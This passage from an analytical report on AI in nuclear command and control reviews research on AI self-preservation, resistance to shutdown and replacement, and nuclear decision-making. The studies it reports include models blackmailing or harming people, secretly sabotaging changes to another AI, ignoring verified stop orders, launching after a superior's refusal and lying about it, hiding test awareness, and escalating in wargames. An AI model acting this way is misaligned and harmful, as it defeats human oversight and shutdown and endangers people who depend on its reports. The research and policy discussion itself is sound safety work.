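The experiment is closer to a case in which a system treats a person as an obstacle. It does not test self-preservation, because nobody had threatened the models with replacement. In another scenario, a protester who posed no danger to others stood between the robot and a warehouse door, and GPT-5.6 shot him in 21 of 30 runs. Three of the five models in the experiment never fired at anyone.

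### What newer models do

Blackmail in the original scenario has almost disappeared from Anthropic's models. According to heise, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has a perfect score on this test. Other developers may have made similar progress. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two published scenarios on models from several companies. All of them refused to steal secrets for a competitor, and in the blackmail scenario they either refused or seemed to be heading towards a refusal when they reached the length limit.

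Such results may mean that the models have become less willing to do harm, or that they have become familiar with one famous test, which newspapers around the world have described. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the second problem is real, at least when developers train on scenarios like those in the test. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to do harm in very similar situations. Harmful behaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained why the harmful act was wrong, it fell to about 3 per cent. Training on far fewer conversations in which Claude advised a person about an ethical dilemma worked equally well, although these conversations looked nothing like the test.

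Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test and reached a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. A good score on a test that resembles a model's training may therefore hide a problem. Kutasov and colleagues accept that even Opus 4.5's score of zero does not guarantee good behavior in situations they have not tested.

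In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues tested models in unfamiliar situations. In one, a model worked as a research agent on a fictional project to change another AI and had already objected to the plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly prevented the change in 11 of 20 runs while presenting its work as legitimate. In eight more runs, it interfered but told the team. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs. Most of the eleven interfered openly in at least some runs.

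Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank models, because they had adjusted the scenario until it produced interesting failures, working mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one Claude model. Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test had any effect.

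Agents may also protect one another, which matters for any plan to have one AI supervise another. Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford told agents to monitor another AI and shut it down if necessary. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that the agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases. The Bulgarian article *ИИ иска право на самозащита* adds that they did so more often when more agents took part and when the shutdown looked more final.

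A subtler bias appears when a model advises on its own replacement. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the test scores of pairs of systems, an old one and a slightly better new one. Each model judged every pair twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. A model that looks only at the scores should give the same advice both times. In over 40 per cent of cases, more than half the models changed their advice to favour whichever system they were playing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5 per cent of cases and GPT-5.2 in 61.3 per cent.

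The bias was greatest when the new system was less than two points better, because a model could then use the cost of switching, for example, as an excuse to keep the old one. Extended reasoning reduced the bias, as did describing the successor as a continuation of the same system. Migliarini and colleagues call the bias self-preservation, but the models might simply have been arguing for whichever side they were on, which would produce the same reversals. In either case, an official who asks a model whether to replace it would get bad advice.

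Nearly all this evidence comes from tests, but in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case from its own offices. An internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in the company's chat that an update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart, but instead left handover notes and warned the researcher. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) quotes Marcus Williams, an OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that this was not yet misalignment but that such preparations could make other incidents worse. Inc. Russia points out that the account comes from OpenAI alone. If it is accurate, the model behaved much as a conscientious employee would, and the reason it gave for staying on was that its user valued an always-running agent.

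Recent system cards suggest that these tendencies are becoming harder to measure. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 often knew it was being tested and did not always say so. Later that month it found that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models had. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. But by September Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

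### Stop orders that an agent cannot verify

The largest recent study of shutdown, *ShutdownMod*, uses records of agents doing ordinary programming work instead of dramatic stories. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into these records and recorded what a model did next. They tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six wordings of the request and ten positions in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

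In the main version, the agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. In a separate version without a signature, most models did much worse. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files that the agents read while working, where the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

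| Model | Did not stop (signature available) | Did not stop (no signature) | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

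When stop requests are unsigned, a model that readily stops for its operator also tends to stop for an impostor. Claude Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of its operator's unsigned requests but obeyed only one from an impostor, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored few of its operator's requests but obeyed most of the impostor's. An agent in a command network would face the same always/never dilemma, because it must always stop for its own officers and never for an enemy who has broken in. The agent would need a way to check stop orders, as launch crews check launch orders.

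Some agents confirmed that a request to stop was genuine and carried on anyway, so signatures do not solve the whole problem. On a set of real programmers' conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had verified the signature. Some agents wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its budget was almost gone, it treated this as a reason to work faster. In the version without signatures, agents silently kept working in about three-quarters of the failures, which a supervisor who watched only for refusals would have missed.

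The tests built from real conversations were also harder for outside judges to recognise as tests. Four of the seven models complied every time in these tests, but Qwen 3.8 27B ignored 18 per cent of plain requests to stop. So failures also occur in scenarios that look realistic, though they are rare with the better models.

### What this means for NC3

These experiments show that some models will harm a person in a fictional scenario to avoid being replaced, and that some will keep working after a real order to stop. The evidence fits an attachment to the current task, sometimes combined with acting out a role from fiction, better than it fits a lasting drive to survive. The experiments do not show that a deployed system would have such a drive.

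A tendency to keep working on a task could still cause trouble in NC3. The DeepMind researchers got full compliance by waiting until the models had finished their work, but an agent that watches a satellite link never finishes. Every shutdown would interrupt it, so compliance would depend on clear instructions about whether the task or the shutdown comes first. Small failure rates would also add up. An agent that ignored 0.3 per cent of stop orders, a rate that 1,000 clean runs cannot rule out, would ignore about one a year if engineers stopped it daily for maintenance. Most of these failures would be harmless, but one could do harm if the agent was sending false warnings to Strategic Command and the engineers could not cut its power.

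A military also cannot assume that a model that tests well in one role will behave well in another. The Claude 4 models had learned to behave well in chats, but this did not carry over to work with tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse under another name. A contractor who retrains a commercial model on classified data and gives it a new name, new tools and a military role would have to test it again from the beginning.

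## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Several research groups have put commercial language models in nuclear roles, but only in simulations. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases to the point of using nuclear weapons. That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are long out of date. Three later studies give very different impressions of how readily a model turns to nuclear weapons, and only one gives the model a superior it can disobey.

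### A tournament between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The table shows how often each model reached the nuclear options.

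| Share of a model's games in which it reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| A threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne's study gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signals, and also as the share in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Both figures can be correct, since each would mean 20 of the 21 games. It is therefore fair to report that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, but not that they started an all-out nuclear war in that many.

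Even the figure for tactical use may be a little high, because it counts every choice at or above the rung for a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher rungs are only threats. A model that went straight from conventional war to threatening its rival's cities would count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

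### Accidents, deadlines and concessions

GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war twice without choosing it, because Payne had built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an option one to three rungs higher, and the rival would not know this was an accident. In one game GPT-5.2 chose to issue a final warning before a strategic strike. In the other it chose a series of tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Accidents turned both choices into all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text makes clear that it did not.

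The accidents are only partly to blame for the model's escalation. An accident could raise a choice by at most three rungs, so it could cause all-out war only if a model had already chosen something at least as extreme as that series of tactical strikes. Real crises have accidents too, and a leader who escalates that far leaves little room for them.

Only Gemini deliberately chose full-scale war. It did so on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions said that the enemy might launch within hours and that the side that struck first would probably survive.

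Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In these, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in only 17 per cent of its games and lost all four games against other models. The other twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Most ended in an outright win by the last turn, and the rest went to whoever held more territory at the deadline. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in every one of its deadline games and won six out of eight. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude escalated about equally far with and without a deadline.

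Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the deadline games also had more alarming instructions, including a statement that success required "decisive nuclear action". The contest over minerals is better evidence of the deadlines' effect, since its scenario does not mention nuclear weapons or any threat to the country's survival. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games there, so a deadline combined with a winner-takes-all rule seems to have been enough to lead to nuclear use.

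This is a problem for anyone testing a model for use in NC3. A tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was too timid, but a missile warning comes with a deadline of less than half an hour. Payne suspects that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but no absolute rule against it, though he adds that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

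The models also never made a concession in about 650 choices, although eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to where they had started, which happened 45 times. Payne calls the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to concede, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

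A simpler explanation is that the game penalized concessions. Each turn, the side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a five-point lead won the game. The models did not see the rungs' numerical values, but they saw the result of every turn. A side that conceded while its rival attacked would lose territory, and ending the crisis peacefully earned no points. The models were also often told that backing down would be a disaster. Their refusal to concede may therefore have been competent play, so it is weak evidence of what they would advise in a crisis where both sides want to avoid war.

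Part of the models' aggression may also have come from the characters they played. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", it was partly repeating those instructions. But the characters can't explain the differences between the models, because all three played both leaders and each kept its own style.

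### Eight models and 380,000 answers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a much simpler test on a much larger scale. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at Scale AI, a company that evaluates models. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios. Half ask how far a country should escalate in a crisis, and the rest deal with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing the countries and adding sentences. They asked eight models each question five times and got about 380,000 answers.

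In one scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal, and the model has to advise the United States. It can recommend doing nothing, threatening more conventional strikes, launching a conventional offensive, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or launching a nuclear first strike. In one run, Gemini rejected the first strike as disproportionate and recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons.

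Each escalation question offered these five kinds of option in random order. The table shows how often each model chose the two nuclear options and how consistently it answered when asked the same question five times.

| Model | Threaten nuclear use | Use nuclear weapons | Questions with five identical answers | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
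| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.75% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.65% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.93% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 0.98% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.74% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.89% | 37% | 27% |

Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of each model's answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests nuclear threats so readily could help make them seem normal. The models refused to answer only six times in the whole study, so a military could not count on a commercial model to refuse nuclear questions.

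A model's answers on escalation poorly predicted its answers on other nuclear questions. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but also recommended nuclear use most often and advised against arms control agreements about 70 per cent of the time. Each of the eight models advised against a country building nuclear weapons at least 98.9 per cent of the time.

### The same question, a different answer

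Across all the models, a model's five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Some disagreements were small, such as recommending a threat of conventional force in one run and its use in another. But for 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For 11 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and no escalation at all in others.

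Someone who asks a model for advice only a few times may not see the full range of its recommendations. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five in response to a particular question. An officer who asks once will probably get a non-nuclear answer, and may conclude that the model would not recommend a nuclear threat. Even if she asks five times, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of the answers will recommend one. A colleague who asks the same question might get that recommendation on the first try.

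Part of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, which allows considerable randomness, and also reshuffled the options each time. An operator could get more consistent answers by lowering the temperature, but this would hide the variation without improving the advice. Consistent answers aren't necessarily restrained either. Gemini was by far the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

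The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. For GLM the figures were 55 and 13 per cent. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since countries have different nuclear strategies and some threaten early use. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China referred to its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But an analyst who puts a model in an adversary's place to predict what the adversary will do could get a frightening forecast based on little more than the country's name.

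Some versions of the scenario included extra sentences stating that the country's survival might be at stake and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. These had a smaller effect, increasing nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant difference for the other five models.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's tournament, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from the tests.

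Part of the difference between Payne's results and the benchmark's comes from how nuclear use is counted. Payne counts a game as nuclear if a model crosses the threshold once, and an average game has about 16 turns and 31 choices between two players. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear, 47 per cent of games would still include nuclear use. In one tally, Payne lists 28 choices at or above the threshold, excluding those on a game's last turn. Even if both sides had crossed it on the last turn of every game, only about one choice in ten would have been nuclear. That is still far above GPT-5.2's rate in the benchmark.

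The tournament also let a crisis build up. A model that had lost ground for ten turns, and whose threats had failed, faced a very different choice from one given a single paragraph about a new crisis. Threats usually did fail. Rivals de-escalated only about a quarter of the time after a nuclear signal, threat or strike. In the benchmark, the model's answers have no consequences for it to respond to.

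The options and instructions differed too. Payne's ladder has many small steps, and the lowest form of nuclear use is one tactical strike on a military target. In the example Jensen and colleagues give, the only form of nuclear use is a first strike against China. A model could well accept the tactical strike and reject the first strike. Payne also asked his models to play a leader in a contest they could win, while the models in the benchmark were asked to give advice.

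A fixed list of options can also lead a model to give answers it would not have given freely. Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 28 of 72 on the other subjects. Only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed included anything nuclear. Most resembled a listed option with added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

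Each study measures how a model responds to one kind of test, so neither shows how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The benchmark is closer to a staff officer asking a model an occasional question, and the tournament is closer to using a model throughout a long crisis. Neither study gave people the same test, so we don't know whether they would have done better. Payne stresses that the tournament's 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

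It is unclear whether simulations make models look more or less dangerous than they are. A model that treats the crisis as a game has no reason to hold back, because nobody will die. But GPT-5.6 behaved better in the delivery robot experiment when its instructions mentioned the simulation.

### When a superior says no

In both studies the enemy is another state. Payne's models deceived their rivals and sometimes attacked them with nuclear weapons, but they did so within the role he had given them, and they had no superior to disobey. The models in the benchmark only gave advice. These results are relevant to the fear that AI will make war between states more likely, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a model would turn on the people it works for.

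Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to that question in *Nuclear Deployed!* because their agents did have a superior. They ran 14,400 simulations with twelve models, all now old. Half of the scenarios were about war, and half were about biology laboratories, where the forbidden act was editing human genes.

The study has three stages:

1. The researchers create a scenario and give the agent a task. In one war scenario it has to resist a foreign invasion, and in the other it has to make its country dominant through war.
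2. The agent acts for up to 30 rounds. It chooses from a short list of actions, such as sending messages, analysing tactics or using various weapons, and one of the weapons is nuclear. Another language model tells it what happens next. Three times out of four, the news is that its last action turned out badly.
3. If the agent has launched a nuclear strike without asking for permission, its superior asks who was responsible. The agent can admit it, deny it, give a vague answer or blame someone else.

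In the second stage, the agent had full authority to act. The instructions encouraged it to ask its superior for permission if it was unsure, but the superior always refused. Most models took the catastrophic action, at rates between 13 and 99 per cent depending on the model and the scenario. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never launched a nuclear strike. Most models launched more often to resist an invasion than to conquer.

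These rates are high partly because the researchers designed the bad news to put the agent under stress and to stop it from fully completing its task by harmless means. When they gave GPT-4o the option of withdrawing from the decision, it took the catastrophic action much less often, though still frequently. The results therefore show what an agent might do when it has no good options left, but they are a poor guide to how often it would take catastrophic action in ordinary work.

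Some agents asked for permission to launch, were refused and launched anyway. This happened in 0 to 80 per cent of the runs that ended in catastrophe, depending on the model and scenario. Models that were better at reasoning were more likely to go ahead after a refusal. The instructions had left the final decision to the agent, so it could reasonably have treated the refusal as advice, even though launching looks like defiance.

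Xu and colleagues removed this ambiguity in a follow-up with GPT-4o. They told the agent that it must have permission before it took the catastrophic action, and ran each scenario 1,000 times. Where the task was to conquer, GPT-4o never launched. Where it was to resist an invasion, the results were as follows:

| Superior's response to requests | Launched without asking | Asked, then launched without permission |
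|---|---|---|
| No answer | 2 in 1,000 | 8 in 1,000 |
| Refusal | 5 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

A clear rule made disobedience rare, much as clear instructions did in the experiments on shutdown. The remaining failure rate of about 1 per cent would be tolerable in an office assistant but far too high for NC3, where the limit for a premature detonation is one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. Xu and colleagues rightly conclude that written instructions can't guarantee safety. This follow-up used only one model, and the reasoning models that more often ignored a refusal in the main experiment might have done worse.

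The agent could also choose to launch throughout the simulation, whatever its superior said. A real agent without launch codes would not have that option, and the simulation had no crews or other officers between the agent's choice and the strike.

### Lying about the launch

In the third stage, many agents that had launched without asking misled their superior about it, most often by blaming someone else. The average rate of deception was 40 per cent when the task had been to conquer and 20 per cent when it had been to resist an invasion.

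In a further test, GPT-4o's deception rate rose from 15 to 72 per cent as the penalty for admitting the launch rose from diplomatic criticism to nuclear retaliation. GPT-4o deceived its superior 44 per cent of the time and an international court 71 per cent of the time.

This is worrying for NC3, because officers who investigate a false warning or an unauthorised order may have to rely partly on the agent's own account. Logging the agent's actions separately, in a record it cannot change, would be safer. But the behaviour isn't evidence of self-preservation. The penalties, such as a blockade, would have fallen on the agent's country, and nobody had threatened to switch the agent off. The agent may have launched after a refusal because it treated its superior as an obstacle to the task, and lied to spare its country a penalty. It could have done both without regarding its superior as a danger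 to itself.

### A test that is still missing

None of these three studies gives a model a nuclear role and also threatens the model itself. The models in *Agentic Misalignment* faced replacement, but they were running an office mailbox. Even taken together, the two sets of results do not show that a model in NC3 would use nuclear weapons to avoid replacement. A model might be willing to threaten a rival state in a game and still accept its own shutdown, or the reverse.

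Researchers could fairly easily test whether an AI agent in a nuclear role would act against an operator who plans to replace it. The agent could sort simulated missile warnings for a duty officer, who has the final say on which ones to pass on. In half of the runs, the agent would learn from a message that the officer plans to replace it after her shift. It would also have ways to stop her, such as reporting her as a security risk or marking doubtful warnings as urgent to leave her no time to arrange the replacement. If it did these things equally often with and without the message, the cause would probably be error or attachment to the task. If it did them much more often with the message, that would be the first direct evidence that a model in a nuclear role might treat its operator as a threat to itself.

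The researchers would have to repeat each run many times, since a model may give different answers to the same question. They should also include a version with a deadline, because GPT-5.2 looked safe until it was given a deadline.

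## What human authorisation prevents, and what it leaves open

An agent in *Nuclear Deployed!* could launch a nuclear strike by choosing it from a list, but in a real command network it would have to get past codes, locks and people. How much these safeguards prevent depends on what the agent does.

### What each barrier stops

Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, so any order from a machine would be invalid. Codes and people have to enforce this rule, because the law alone can't stop a message.

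If an agent with access to military communications sent the crews a launch order it had written, they would compare the order's codes with those on the sealed cards in their safes, which are not on any network, and would reject it. An agent that tried to operate the missiles directly would lack the unlock codes, which arrive only with a valid order. It might instead try to talk an officer into helping, since language models can be persuasive. But one officer can't launch a missile alone, so the agent would have to convince several people, some of them in different places.

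| What an AI might do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Send crews a launch order of its own | Authentication codes, which crews check against sealed cards |
| Launch a missile without an order | Unlock codes, and crews who have to act |
| Set off a warhead directly | Coded locks, one of which opens only to a pattern that a person enters |
| Persuade one officer to help | The two-person rule, and launch procedures that need several people |
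| Mislead the president into giving a genuine order | The judgment of the president and of the staff who assess the warning |
| Hold back or delay a message | Backup links, and people who notice that something is missing |

Codes and locks are strong protection against a machine that tries to launch by itself. Their designers meant them to stop spies, terrorists and disobedient officers, and an AI without the codes is no better placed to launch than any of those people. Software that helped officers write the launch message would pose a greater risk, because it could change the message before anyone attached the codes. An officer could catch a change by comparing the finished message with the president's words.

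None of this helps if a false warning leads the president to give a genuine order. Sole authority makes this worse, because the president can decide to launch alone, even though it takes several people to launch a missile. But a false warning is unlikely to reach him unless the teams at NORAD and Strategic Command believe it first.

The codes and locks also don't ensure that messages arrive. A missing message could prevent a legitimate launch, which would violate the "always" demand, but it could also contribute to a mistaken launch. For example, if software withheld a radar report that showed no missiles, the president would have to decide based on the satellite warning alone.

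Outsiders know much less about the procedures in other countries and can't safely assume that all nine nuclear-armed states have equally good locks.

### What governments have promised

The five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises have all promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Arms Control Association has collected the wording, which varies in ways that matter:

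| Source | Wording | What a human must control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Information and execution |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
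| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Information and execution |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified |
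| Pakistan, in a statement to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |

A government could keep the promise Biden and Xi made even if AI had written the president's entire briefing, as long as the president then made the decision. The clause in section 1638 is about execution, so crews who carry out an order by hand would satisfy it. The 2022 text goes further because it covers actions critical to "informing" a decision, but as Shanahan points out, it does not mention AI. It also doesn't explain what counts as human involvement in informing a president, so an analyst who only forwards a machine's report would count as involved, as would one who checks it against raw data.

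The American promise of 2026 applies "in all cases", but it omits the 2022 text's reference to "all actions critical to" informing the president. One person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy the literal wording, though the drafters may not have intended this. The Pentagon's standard definition of "in the loop" doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it covers selecting and authorising targets, not preparing information.

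Russia's promise that human judgment plays a "decisive role" still allows machines a large role. Pakistan supports the principle and urges other nuclear states to adopt it, but this falls short of a promise about its own weapons. China said in a 2025 white paper that humans must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons must stay under human control.

Israel and North Korea are not on the association's list. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly explain how it controls them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. Outsiders can't tell whether "automatic" means that a machine would make the decision or that officers would follow a plan made in advance.

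On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, quotes the resolution. It urges nuclear states to publish policies that keep command systems using AI under human control and ensure that they "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The United States and Russia were among the states that opposed the resolution, although both say they already keep humans in control.

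Their positions on similar proposals help to explain this. Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law. The United States has preferred voluntary guidelines, but it removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from the draft of even a voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023. Nuclear states may also be reluctant to publish details that would help an enemy understand their command systems. Russia is right that the terms are vague, but "decisive role" is no clearer, and states that object to a vague term should propose a definition.

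### A defence bill and a summit

Congress could define human control more precisely in the annual defence bill. The House passed its version for 2027 by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version would create a programme to record and fix problems with AI systems across the Defense Department. Democrats had blocked the Senate from starting debate on 14 July, and their leader cited military action against Iran and the size of the budget.

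MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee's version would have the department build an "ecosystem" for using AI agents and would allow a separate military command for autonomous systems. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for the final bill to include robust limits. A record of AI failures would be valuable because nobody outside the department can now say how often military software misleads its users. But the plan for agents would put more of them on the networks that nuclear staff may get information from.

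In July, the Arms Control Association reported no active talks between the major nuclear states on how to put human control into practice. The United States and China have since made some progress. After a summit in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Brookings scholar Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said each government would first need a way to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on.

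Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, because it would cover conventional as well as nuclear war. But it is weaker, because a person can be involved in an operation without controlling it.

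It also rests on Bessent's description in a television interview. Xi said more generally that China and the United States should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

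Even a precise promise would be hard to verify, since no state will let a rival inspect its command software. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that states would assume their enemies had connected early warning directly to launch. Talks could reduce that suspicion without proving anything about the software.

### What human doubt achieved

All the promises depend on a human noticing when something is wrong. People have noticed at least twice, when warning systems mistakenly reported an attack.

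In 1960, staff at the Greenland radar station realised that the reported Soviet attack was only the Moon. In a well-known account of the same alarm, NORAD's deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. He was told New York, which made a Soviet attack hard to believe.

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. It later turned out that sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the alarm.

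Petrov kept a false warning from reaching Soviet leaders as a real one at a very tense time, less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. The common claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably an exaggeration, because on Podvig's account of Soviet procedures, the leaders could have prepared their forces and then waited for actual explosions before retaliating.

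Slemon and Petrov both used knowledge that did not come from the sensor that raised the alarm. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in a million, and the warning system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. The chance that an alarm is real is then only about one in a thousand. If a radar with the same error rate independently confirms the alarm, the chance rises to about 50 per cent.

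In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack that night might be one in a thousand before any alarm. A single alarm would then raise it to about 50 per cent. Software could take the starting figure into account, but somebody would have to choose that figure without good data. An officer who knows where Khrushchev is, or what an American first strike would look like, is roughly estimating the same figure.

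These cases show that human doubt can work, but not how reliably, because a bad enough failure in an earlier false alarm might have led to a nuclear war that left nobody to record it. Experiments are better evidence of how often people fail to question a machine.

### When people follow the machine

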